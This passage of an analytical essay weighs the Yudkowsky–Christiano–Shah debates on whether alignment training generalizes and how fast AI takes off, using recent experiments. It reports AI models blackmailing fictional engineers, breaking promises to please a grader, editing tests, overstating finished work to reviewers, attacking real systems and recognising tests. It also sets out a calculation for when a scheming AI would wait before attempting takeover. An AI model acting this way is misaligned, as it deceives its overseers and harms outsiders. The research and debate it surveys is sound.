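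The model with the extra material did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which covered subjects including deception, cheating, harmful advice and mental health. When Jagadeesh and colleagues narrowed the training to conversations about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and cheating unrelated to health. It also improved on health when they left health and science out of the training.

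They also tried to undo the training. Prompts that told the model to play a harmful character had less effect on it than on the comparison model, although both responded equally well to prompts that asked for helpful behaviour. In another test, they trained models to give bad medical advice. A model that had already learned the good traits became somewhat worse at health questions but kept much more of its good behaviour elsewhere than a comparison model that had received no reinforcement learning. This test is less convincing because, as the researchers acknowledge, ordinary reinforcement learning might account for some of the difference.

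These experiments are some evidence against Soares's claim that nothing pulls an AI towards the goals its developers prefer. In today's language models, good traits seem to be connected, so training one tends to strengthen others. The same connections may explain why bad traits spread. If so, the connections can pull a model towards good or bad traits, and developers still have to make sure that training strengthens the good ones.

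Yudkowsky could accept all of this. He expected training on safe examples to produce good behaviour in other safe examples, and people or their software can score every benchmark here. The word "corrigibility" can also mislead, because Jagadeesh and colleagues use it for openness to correction in conversations about, for instance, a business decision. A model that readily admits an error in a business plan may never have had the power, or a reason, to prevent its own shutdown.

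### Learning to please the grader

A model may also score well because it has learned to do whatever the grader rewards. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that cares about honesty and one that cares about the grader's approval will behave the same way. Yudkowsky worried in 2022 that an AI would learn exactly what produced high ratings, including the raters' mistakes.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, found a way to separate these explanations. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents describe what the grader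 rewards and what the leadership wants but never how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate an example.

The researchers then gave a programming task to two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in the same run of reinforcement learning. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training. In the task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can finish only by breaking the promise.

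| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Percentages can be misleading near 0 or 100, so for their main comparisons Højmark and colleagues used log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of an event. The change of belief roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's by nearly 70. In a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the late version's behavior also depended much more on beliefs about the grader than the early version's did.

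The researchers found a similar trend in choices with no moral significance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They tested four versions of o3 on 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, the later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed much less when two of these others conflicted with each other, so training did not simply make the model more responsive to everything it had read.

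To check the method, they trained three copies of another model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tried to tell which was which. This mostly worked, but the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They also tested models that Redwood Research had rewarded for passing programming tests by any means, which taught the models to edit the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference on a point of programming style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

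Of these studies, this one most directly supports Yudkowsky's 2021 worry. The late version of o3 understood that its developers wanted honesty, and in one transcript it recalled this before deciding to deceive the supervisor. Shah and Ngo had hoped that such understanding would help, but here long training on a different reward seems to have weakened its influence on what the model did.

Shah could answer that OpenAI had not yet trained these versions to be safe. He could also point out that when the model had learned that the grader rewards honesty, the late version broke its promise less often than the early one. Good supervision would then produce increasingly good behaviour for as long as it lasts. But developers can't supervise everything, and Højmark and colleagues expect a model of this kind to be least reliable where nobody can check its work.

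They also doubt that more alignment training always solves the problem. If a model seeks the grader's approval, correction may only teach it what the grader rewards in one more situation, without changing what it pursues. Some of the same researchers had found earlier that alignment training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

The evidence is limited because it comes from a single run of one model family and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. A negative result on another model might mean only that that model had not absorbed the documents, and a more capable model might notice that someone had implanted the belief.

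### Why variety can help or hurt

Højmark and colleagues' explanation for the trend is that a trick for passing one kind of test helps only on that kind, while working out what the grader wants helps on almost all of them. *Physics of RL* studies this idea in a simplified mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, such reasoning can dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

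Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Teun van der Weij led the work and tested the framework on real models with researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood. The framework similarly predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks.

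In the work on Claude, by contrast, variety helped. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more complicated instructions to their safety training, and the model's behaviour on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster, even though it never needed the tools. The two findings are compatible if variety strengthens whatever the different tasks reward in common, which may be honesty and care in good safety training and the grader's approval in training for capability. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where its tasks reward cheating, and that developers also need rewards consistent with the constitution.

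Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a report from everyday use, suggests how this might look outside an experiment. It describes AIs that write misleadingly favourable accounts of their own work, sometimes persuading an AI reviewer that they have finished work they haven't. When the AIs set up the reviewers themselves, they sometimes give instructions that lead to softer reviews. The report tentatively attributes this to a general habit of playing down problems, learned in training. The observations had no controls, so they can't establish the cause. But the behaviour is close to what Yudkowsky would expect from an AI whose raters can't easily see whether its work is good.

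### Larger models and later generations

Most of these experiments change the situation while keeping the model's capabilities about the same, but the 2021 dispute was also about what happens when the model becomes more capable.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had developed them for.

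This shows that a method can carry over when developers apply it again to a larger model, but not that a model will keep behaving well as it becomes more capable. Christiano thought developers could help ensure that by continuing to train the model. An increase of 4.7 times is modest compared with the leap that worried Yudkowsky, though his view would have looked stronger if a method had failed across even this small step.

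Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail and sabotage tests, and Kutasov and colleagues report improvements on later models too. They say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at different scales, since most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

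A later incident showed that such scores can miss serious misalignment. During cybersecurity exercises, a configuration error connected several Claude models to the real internet, although they had been told they had no access to it. Some then attacked real systems. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos 5's behaviour the most worrying and acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this serious.

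Anthropic later built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these numbers. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

Yudkowsky's side can point out that a capable model passed its checks and then behaved badly in a situation nobody had thought to test. Shah's side can say that the model was pursuing the exercise it had been given, that it didn't try to hide evidence of its actions, and that later models did better. Anthropic also found that adding alignment tasks to reinforcement learning made models less likely to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. Neither side predicted that one model would do much worse and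 later ones would partly recover.

Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher who studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment is therefore better evidence that broad improvement is possible than that developers usually achieve it.

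### The case that nobody has tested

None of these experiments involved a system that could overpower its developers. The engineers in the blackmail scenarios were fictional. The researchers who caught o3 breaking its promise could read its reasoning and switch it off. Even the models that attacked real computers could not have stopped Anthropic from retraining them.

An ordinary experiment can't fill this gap, because a capable AI may recognize a staged opportunity to seize power, and a real opportunity would be the first critical try.

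In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expected good results on weaker systems, so the encouraging results do little to change their minds.

When both sides expect a safety method to work, its success is only weak evidence for the more optimistic side. Suppose an optimist gave a 90% chance that a method would work on next year's model, and a pessimist gave 80%. If it works, the odds should move towards the optimist's view by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If it fails, they should move towards the pessimist's view by a factor of 0.2/0.1, or 2. Many independent successes would add up, but successes with similar models and similar tests are not independent.

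Shah's side takes the results seriously for a different reason. Each experiment presents the model with something new, such as a tool, a subject or a temptation. If training keeps working across these changes, it might also keep working when the AI becomes more powerful. Yudkowsky answers that greater power is unlike the other changes because it gives the AI a way to succeed by defying people.

Both sides should judge good and bad results by the same standard. If good behaviour in weak models is little evidence about powerful ones, then so is some of the bad behaviour. Developers greatly reduced Sonnet 4's blackmail with a small set of written advice, for example, and Yudkowsky did not expect the fatal problem to look like that. Anyone who counts that success as evidence for Shah must also count the failure of Mythos 5 as evidence against him.

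Later generations of models could still provide better evidence. Developers could keep a set of unfamiliar situations out of training, give each generation the same kind of safety training, and record how often the models misbehave in those situations. If Shah is right that understanding helps, misbehaviour should become rarer as models improve, including in situations further from their training. He would find a steady increase hard to explain. Soares could more easily explain a steady decrease, because he expected tests to look good until a sudden change in ability.

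Applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to several generations of models that have completed their safety training could test Shah's and Yudkowsky's views more rigorously. If each generation knew more about how its graders work but cared less about the graders' preferences when these conflicted with what the developers wanted, Yudkowsky's argument about faulty ratings would look weaker, because the models would have understood the difference and followed the intended goal. If the grader's influence kept growing despite safety training, Shah would have to explain why better understanding had not helped.

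These comparisons will probably become harder to make, and low rates of misbehaviour harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognize when they are being tested on whose wishes they follow, and choose the answer they think the testers want. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from what it writes.

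## If AI improves gradually, do developers get warnings they can use?

Comparing one generation of models with the next helps only if several generations separate today's AI from the first AI that could take over. Christiano expected several generations, and had explained why in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". At Ngo's request, Yudkowsky responded to the essay section by section on 14 September 2021, and he and Christiano then argued about his objections (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

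They disagreed about how much AI will have changed the world before anyone builds a superintelligence. They spent much less time on the separate question of whether developers would learn anything useful along the way.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano proposed using world economic output to distinguish slow from fast takeoff. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

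Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and one that doubles in a single year grows 100%. Christiano put actual growth in 2021 at 3–4% a year, which doubles the economy about every 20 years.

The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise almost any one-year doubling would pass the test, because output would also at least double over a four-year period that included it.

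A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, gives a simple model in which people produce 1 unit a year and AI adds an amount that triples every year. Total output first doubles in one year when AI's output grows from 1 unit to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced only 1/81 of a unit, so the total was just over 1. The total almost doubled in those four years, and ordinary growth in what people produce would make up the difference, so this only just counts as a slow takeoff.

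If AI's output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as people. By then, AI would have added only about 12% to total output, so the takeoff would be fast. The result therefore depends on how quickly AI's output grows once it is large enough to matter. The commenter gave fast takeoff a 40–50% chance by this test, up from an earlier 30%.

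Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for historical cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The three centuries after 1300 come close, because output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before them. But they don't technically qualify, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200.

Christiano argued that "slow" takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the large effects may come sooner relative to superintelligence but later in calendar time.

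### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

Christiano's argument starts from the claim that valuable fields usually attract many people, and that what many people work on usually improves steadily. In a later conversation, "Christiano and Yudkowsky", he stressed that these are claims about what is typical, and that jumps become less likely as a field gets more crowded. He expected the AI field to be very crowded by the time AI could transform the world, because such AI would be worth an enormous amount.

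Yudkowsky often cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as an example of a sudden jump. Christiano replied that this is what happens when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers have set the record. He estimated that spending on AI research was roughly $10 billion in 2021 and expected it to reach trillions a year. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

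The essay also argues that if somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody else could have raised half as much six months earlier. That would have paid for an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and its owner would have made huge profits for six months.

Christiano thought AI research would be the most important use of these earlier systems. He expected "crappy coding assistants", then slightly better ones, and eventually AI that made the whole field move twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three months. He argued that if one AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an AI that could do so in a month would have existed years earlier and done it first.

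However, Christiano considered a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds. In his view, pausing the use of AI for research could make the later change more abrupt, because the unused ability would build up in the meantime.

### Nuclear piles, aeroplanes and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that it would have almost as large an effect. He argued that an earlier system can have 95% of the technology and far less than 10% of the impact. He wrote that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He could not think of an online shop with 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, or a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

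Yudkowsky's clearest example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite under a stadium in Chicago. An hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could. Each neutron in a pile leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation. Yudkowsky compared *k* = 0.999 with *k* = 1.001. After 10,000 generations, *k* = 0.999 leaves less than one neutron for every 20,000 at the start, while *k* = 1.001 multiplies the starting number by about 22,000.

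The example shows that a tiny change can have an enormous effect, but also that people can see such a change coming. Below the threshold, each starting neutron produces a chain of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons on average, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Physicists who count neutrons as they enlarge the pile can therefore tell that they are getting close to the threshold.

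AI developers would need a similar quantity to measure. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly the quality of AI's output rises for a fixed investment. Yudkowsky thought both were worth measuring but might have little to do with the danger. When Christiano asked whether people could measure the overall speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky replied, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

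They also disagreed about what to conclude from chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky said have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but nothing like 10% of humanity's impact. Christiano attributed this gap to the fact that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful. He argued that a trait can change very quickly when nobody is trying to improve it, but AI developers will be trying to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more steadily.

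Yudkowsky replied that the reason for the human leap matters less than the fact that it was possible. Natural selection added a fairly small number of genes to an animal adapted to a chimpanzee's life, and the resulting species could eventually build nuclear power plants. He concluded that some small design changes must greatly increase generality, whether or not anyone is looking for them.

A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepted that such changes probably existed, but thought the real question was whether AI developers would fail to find the equivalent ones early. This is a better question than whether evolution resembles engineering, because Christiano's argument requires developers to find the important changes while their systems are still weak, and Yudkowsky's requires them to miss at least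 one until the systems are strong.

The general record of technology favours Christiano. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts found no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely for AGI than for technologies in general, where such jumps are very rare. It measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it equalled. *Foom and Doom 1* includes a concession from a 2025 exchange that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, and gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. Yudkowsky only needs AI to be an exception, but the record is a good reason not to be confident that it will be.

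### An AI that waits

Yudkowsky also objected that an AI can choose not to give a warning. He wrote that an AI able to hide 95% of what it does from its operators will come before one able to hide everything, perhaps two hours before. The earlier AI will do nothing suspicious because it does not want to be caught. Even if its ability to hide rises smoothly, its behaviour changes all at once when it becomes confident of success.

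Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 0.9. It does better by cooperating until its chance of a successful takeover exceeds 90%. Developers would see the same good behaviour whether that chance was 10% or 89%.

Whether the AI attacks depends heavily on how much it values cooperation. If it expects its developers to replace it next month with a model that has other goals, cooperation may be worth only 0.05 to it, and it might attack with a 10% chance of winning. Developers would then probably see a failed attempt. The calculation also assumes that the AI can judge its own chances accurately. A system that overestimated them would reveal its intentions by attacking too soon. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason not to count on such a warning, but it doesn't rule one out.

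He expected an even earlier AI to understand its situation only partly and avoid some of the things its operators would object to. He thought the operators would most likely be pleased that it knew what they considered bad, and so would mistake the warning for success.

Operators might also wait until their AI passed some threshold before revealing what it could do. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could design nanotechnology, but not well enough to save the world. Its operators would keep quiet until it improved, because showing it off would bring unwelcome attention and achieve nothing. Outsiders would then see a sudden jump even if insiders had watched steady progress.

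### Will regulation hide AI's progress?

Yudkowsky also thought that regulation would keep AI's economic effects small until very late. He argued that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time went on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save little time. He made similar points about housing, aircraft and medical technology. In his main scenario, economic growth stays at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

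Christiano replied that AI could help people make things such as factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Some governments might refuse, but he thought it unlikely that they all would. Yudkowsky pointed out that the whole developed world rejects open borders, despite the economic gains he thought they would bring.

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Eli Dourado doubts that AI will do much for economic growth. A commenter on the essay thought regulation would matter much less once the stakes were higher. When growth is 2–3% a year, countries can obstruct new technology without losing much. If some countries were growing by 20–30%, others would see that they were falling behind and copy them.

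At the end of the night, Christiano said his main update was about what Yudkowsky expected. He had thought Yudkowsky expected companies to come out of nowhere with hugely profitable AI. He now understood that Yudkowsky expected a world-ending AI to come out of nowhere, but not necessarily a profitable one, because governments and general sluggishness would get in the way of profits. This made their views harder to tell apart in advance. Yudkowsky agreed that if AI clearly caused 10% annual growth, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, though it would also be consistent with his own model.

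The objection weakens Christiano's test more than his hope for warnings. A rule that keeps self-driving cars off the road also keeps them out of the growth figures, but a laboratory can still study the AI that drives them. Another commenter on Dourado's essay argued that obstacles to economic growth are a reason to expect a slow takeoff with smaller economic effects, rather than a sudden one. Governments and the public would still get less warning, because they are more likely to notice a transformed economy than a test result from inside a company.

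### The cheetah investor

On 4 November, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried arguing about the past instead of the future. Yudkowsky described general intelligence as a product, G, that brains make. G can do many things, but beating a specialist takes a very large amount of it. As late as 1,000 years ago, he said, people did not have enough G to travel faster than a cheetah.

He then imagined a company, Cheetahs Inc., whose owner, unlike natural selection, can copy competitors and invest in anything with predictable returns. The owner wants faster animals and envies falcons, but sees no reason to copy human brains, because people are slow. By the time people build cars, it is too late for the cheetah business to respond. Even sensible investors might likewise ignore the line of research that leads to AGI, because other AI is more profitable until shortly before AGI arrives.

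This directly challenged Christiano's mechanism. He had agreed that his view depended on world-changing AI coming from a crowded, mainstream part of the field. If the money goes to AI's equivalent of the cheetahs, few teams may be working on the path to AGI, and one of them could make a large jump.

Christiano could not at first see what stood for what. He worked it out as follows:

- Natural selection making faster cheetahs is like engineers making more profitable robots.
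- Natural selection making cleverer humans is like other engineers making more powerful AGI.
- Humans eventually building cars is like AGI eventually making better robots.

He labelled the successive AGIs AGI(1), AGI(2) and so on, up to AGI(*n*), which takes over the world. Yudkowsky accepted all this and added that if AI followed human history exactly, AGI(*n*) would become able to build more profitable robots an hour before it could take over, though this was not his median estimate.

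Christiano then asked how long before the takeover an AGI would first be useful for replacing the people who design robots. It might be an hour, or it might be two years. Yudkowsky asked to talk instead about when an AGI could run as a better robot, and both agreed that the two were very different. Yudkowsky said that if an AI could replace the designers, he would assume the world was ending or had already ended.

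Christiano said the analogy covered only when humans became better runners than cheetahs, and had no equivalent of an AI that replaces the designers, "which is where all of the action and disagreement is". He thought an early AGI could be a poor robot and still be extremely valuable for research, especially AGI research, and that this stage would begin years before a takeover. Investors would then have good reason to fund the AGI line, even if Yudkowsky was right that it was separate from the rest of AI.

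The cheetah story leaves this possibility out because nobody in it is designing cheetahs, so it has no job in which a small amount of G could help. Software engineers, by contrast, already do work that an AI can partly take over, and their work includes building the next AI. The analogy shows that investors can overlook a general technology that loses to specialists, but not that they would overlook one that sped up their own research.

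Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether research needs a special kind of brain. Christiano thought the brain needed for research was much like the one needed to control a body well. He expected a human brain adapted to an elephant's body to beat ordinary elephants, even without tools. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether it was a crux. If research and robotics need similar AI, money spent on one will also advance the other.

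On 5 November Yudkowsky gave a less abrupt version of his view. He expected a new component to make general intelligence start working, perhaps so slowly at first that people would have to keep pushing it along, and then to speed up, as human progress did. He contrasted this with turning up a dial by 50% and having everything happen 50% faster. In another log, Christiano had said that AI systems improve gradually, and Yudkowsky had replied that at some high enough level "things go whooosh". Both men still allowed for a period in which AI helps with research but needs people. They disagreed about how long it would last and how much AI would achieve during it.

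### Gradual progress and useful feedback

In his comments on "Takeoff Speeds", Yudkowsky described a scenario that passes Christiano's test. A company uses fairly crude AI to persuade voters to allow open borders and more housing, and world output doubles in four years. Yudkowsky argued that this would make no difference, because real AGI would come afterwards and everyone would still die.

Gradual progress can also be quick. If the speed of AI research doubled after 12 months, then after another 6, then after another 3, and so on, infinitely many doublings would take only 24 months. Real progress would hit limits, but developers could still have little time even without a sudden jump.

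The researcher Tom Davidson gave more realistic estimates in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He estimated the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. He gave about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years, and about a 25% chance that it would take less than one. These times were short partly because he expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy. Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but still dangerous to ski down.

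Developers may also have time and fail to use it. Christiano's essay predicts that powerful AI will arrive in a world where "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky answered with the example of COVID, which came in fairly predictable waves. Governments were alarmed in their own way, he wrote, but did not rush to build more vaccine factories. The policies that he and his friends would have chosen were not even being discussed.

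A year-long warning could therefore be of very little use. Developers would have to notice the failure, work out what caused it, have a remedy, and have enough time to apply it before somebody builds a stronger AI. Christiano's economic argument is mainly a reason to expect more time.

### The warning sign that nobody can fix

Shah and Yudkowsky includes a scenario, written by Yudkowsky for Shah, in which developers notice a scaled-up MuZero becoming dangerous. DeepMind staff are still debating whether to let the system trade stocks when it visibly starts trying to manipulate people, and there is "an enormous fuss". Yudkowsky was willing to assume that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, understood the danger. He said that humanity dies with an unrealistic amount of dignity in this version, and that it would realistically die much faster.

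Understanding the manipulation does not save anyone, because the developers' only remedies would hide it without removing it. If they responsibly stop, they can only wait for somebody else to destroy the world.

Shah suggested that the company's reaction to the early manipulation might affect the chance of disaster, but he did not think it was the main issue. He agreed that developers would be in trouble if alignment was as hard as Yudkowsky believed and nobody had already arranged to prevent a race. This concession is important, but it depends on alignment being that hard. Because the scenario assumes that no remedy exists, it shows that a warning is useless to developers who cannot find one, but leaves open whether they could.

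There is a good case that the warning would help researchers look for a remedy. Until the system manipulates someone, they can only guess how manipulation will arise. Once they have an example, they can retrain the system with part of its data removed, see whether the behaviour disappears, and test each proposed remedy on copies. They may also be able to show the failure to rival companies and governments, which could slow the race that makes the scenario so hopeless.

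A remedy that addresses the cause of a failure should also work on related failures that developers did not use to design it. If they train an AI not to manipulate people in stock trading and it also stops manipulating them in medicine, they have probably changed something more general. If it stops only in stock trading, they have probably hidden the warning sign without fixing the cause. An AI that knew about all the checks could pass this test by behaving well in each, but the test would catch many superficial remedies.

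### What happened when developers saw real warning signs

By 2026, developers had faced several smaller versions of this problem. In the easiest case, faulty training data made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in Russian. Once Anthropic's researchers had found the cause, they could correct it without any new ideas.

The blackmail by Claude 4 models in 2025 was more like Yudkowsky's scenario, because the models acted against the people in charge of them, although those people were fictional. One of Anthropic's responses came close to what he had predicted, because it largely removed the warning sign but not the tendency behind it. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests almost stopped the blackmail, but the model still misbehaved in less familiar situations.

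After the training on advice about ethical dilemmas, Sonnet 4 also did better in a broad audit for other misconduct, so this training seems to have addressed at least part of the cause of the blackmail. The researchers attributed the blackmail to gaps in earlier safety training. Their explanation and remedy may not cover every case.

It also took work that Yudkowsky's fictional developers had no chance to do. The researchers compared several remedies on the same model and learned that the most obvious one was among the worst. If they had measured only blackmail, they might have been satisfied with that remedy.

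The case of Claude Mythos 5 is less encouraging. Anthropic's checks before release missed how far the model would go. The company learned this only after a configuration error connected several Claude models to the real internet during security exercises and some of them attacked real systems. The warning came from an accident that harmed outsiders, and developers were fortunate that the model was too weak to do more harm.

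Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as a simulation, a kind of study that an early failure makes possible. Newer models took severely harmful actions in it much less often than Mythos 5, but still did so about 30% of the time. They did so only after recognizing that it was a simulation, so the figure may overstate what they would do to real systems. Adding alignment tasks to reinforcement learning may address one cause of the behavior, but the problem is far from solved. The published results do not settle whether the added tasks addressed that cause or the newer models mainly became better at recognizing simulations.

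These cases count against Yudkowsky's claim that developers who see a warning can do nothing except hide it. They are much weaker evidence about the AI he feared most, one that waits until it can win, because somebody noticed every failure on the list and none of these models could have stopped its developers from examining it to find out what had gone wrong.

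## Why was it so hard to turn the disagreement into a bet?

Christiano wanted a bet because he was tired of hearing that people who reason as he does get surprised by reality. Yudkowsky's favourite example of such a surprise was AlphaGo. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the log of 20–21 September 2021, the two first tried to work out how surprising it had been. Christiano recalled that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind rated its later system AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which at the earlier rate was 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and a generous rating method, he put AlphaZero roughly ten years ahead of schedule, twice his estimate from earlier that day.

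He still thought this proved little about a crowded field. Yudkowsky wrote that "trend lines permit anything," and suspected that people can always look back and find a measure that makes the past seem orderly.

Christiano concluded that they should predict something in advance. He offered to bet on the economic value of language models, test scores, robotics, wages, the size of industries, the price of computing power, or what someone else would think of AI progress in five years. Yudkowsky could also name any other quantity, hear Christiano's forecast and choose which side of the bet to take. They eventually agreed on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

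### Two people extending the same line

The disagreement was hard to turn into a bet partly because they forecast the near future in the same way. For a question about the next three years, each would look up the trend and extend it, as a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) would. Superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed at the time.

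Yudkowsky did propose one trend. He expected the time between an AI first becoming competent at a task and beating every human at it to keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano was keen, and suggested measuring how long AI took to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of an Olympiad medallist. But Yudkowsky expected that someone would collect the past times and find that they were shrinking, that Christiano would then forecast more of the same, and that each of them would claim the trend as his own.

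Christiano complained that Yudkowsky avoided almost any prediction about the years before the end, and Yudkowsky replied, "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days." Cotra thought there had to be something to bet on, because if Yudkowsky expected the end to surprise superforecasters, he should disagree with them about something earlier. Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upwards but could not say which, just as he could not have said in 2015 that Go would be next.

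Yudkowsky wanted to bet on many trends at once. He compared this to buying options, contracts that pay out when a price moves sharply. He argued that if Christiano really thought the world was so orderly, Christiano ought to sell cheap insurance against trends breaking upwards. Christiano was willing to sell at slightly better than market odds, but Cotra pointed out that his view didn't imply that options were overpriced. She also suggested choosing a set of AI tests and counting how many improved faster than the growth in model size would predict. Yudkowsky worried about how Christiano would define a break, and expected that both of them would look up how often trends had broken before.

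Each man felt that the other was being evasive. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he named an event, he was told that the present world was too unlike the conditions Christiano's argument was about. He thought someone with such an orderly picture of the world should be able to make predictions that no ordinary superforecaster would dare to make. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky dismissed his way of reasoning because of its record but wouldn't name a future case in which it would fail. He said that if they agreed about everything before the end, "surely there is no track record distinction between them".

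Christiano was right about the track record. But Yudkowsky's complaint is also fair, because Christiano's argument about investment applies mainly to crowded fields with a lot of money at stake, and by his own account even language modelling was not very competitive in 2021. His offer to bet on any number didn't fully make up for this because, as he admitted, whoever knows more about the numbers can win such bets without having the better method.

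### Concentrated and spread-out forecasts

Christiano put most of his probability on unexciting outcomes, while Yudkowsky spread his more widely. Cotra pointed out, though, that Yudkowsky was more confident than Christiano that powerful AGI would come soon.

Suppose two such forecasters compete to predict sudden jumps across a long list of AI projects. The first gives each project a 10% chance of a jump, and the second gives it 20%. They score themselves in bits, where one bit doubles a forecaster's weight relative to the other's.

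- **If a project jumps,** the second forecaster gains log₂(0.20/0.10) = 1 bit.
- **If nothing unusual happens,** the first forecaster gains log₂(0.90/0.80), or about 0.17 bits.

The second forecaster loses a little credit on each uneventful project, and about six of these losses offset the gain from one jump. That forecaster therefore comes out ahead if more than about one project in seven jumps. The wrong person could easily win a short contest.

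The scoring also works only if the forecasters agree on the list of projects beforehand. If one of them brings up a project because it has just jumped, the score leaves out those that didn't.

### Bets that pay out too late

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most clearly about economic growth. Christiano expected world output to double in four years, and Yudkowsky expected the world to end before that happened. Christiano could collect on a bet about this if he was right, but Yudkowsky could not, because nobody would be left to pay him.

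In the comments on his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky slightly earlier, once it was clear that there would not be four years of fast growth. One sign would be if growth reached 50% in a year after being below 10% the year before. He admitted that it was "kind of unsatisfying" to settle a bet right before the end.

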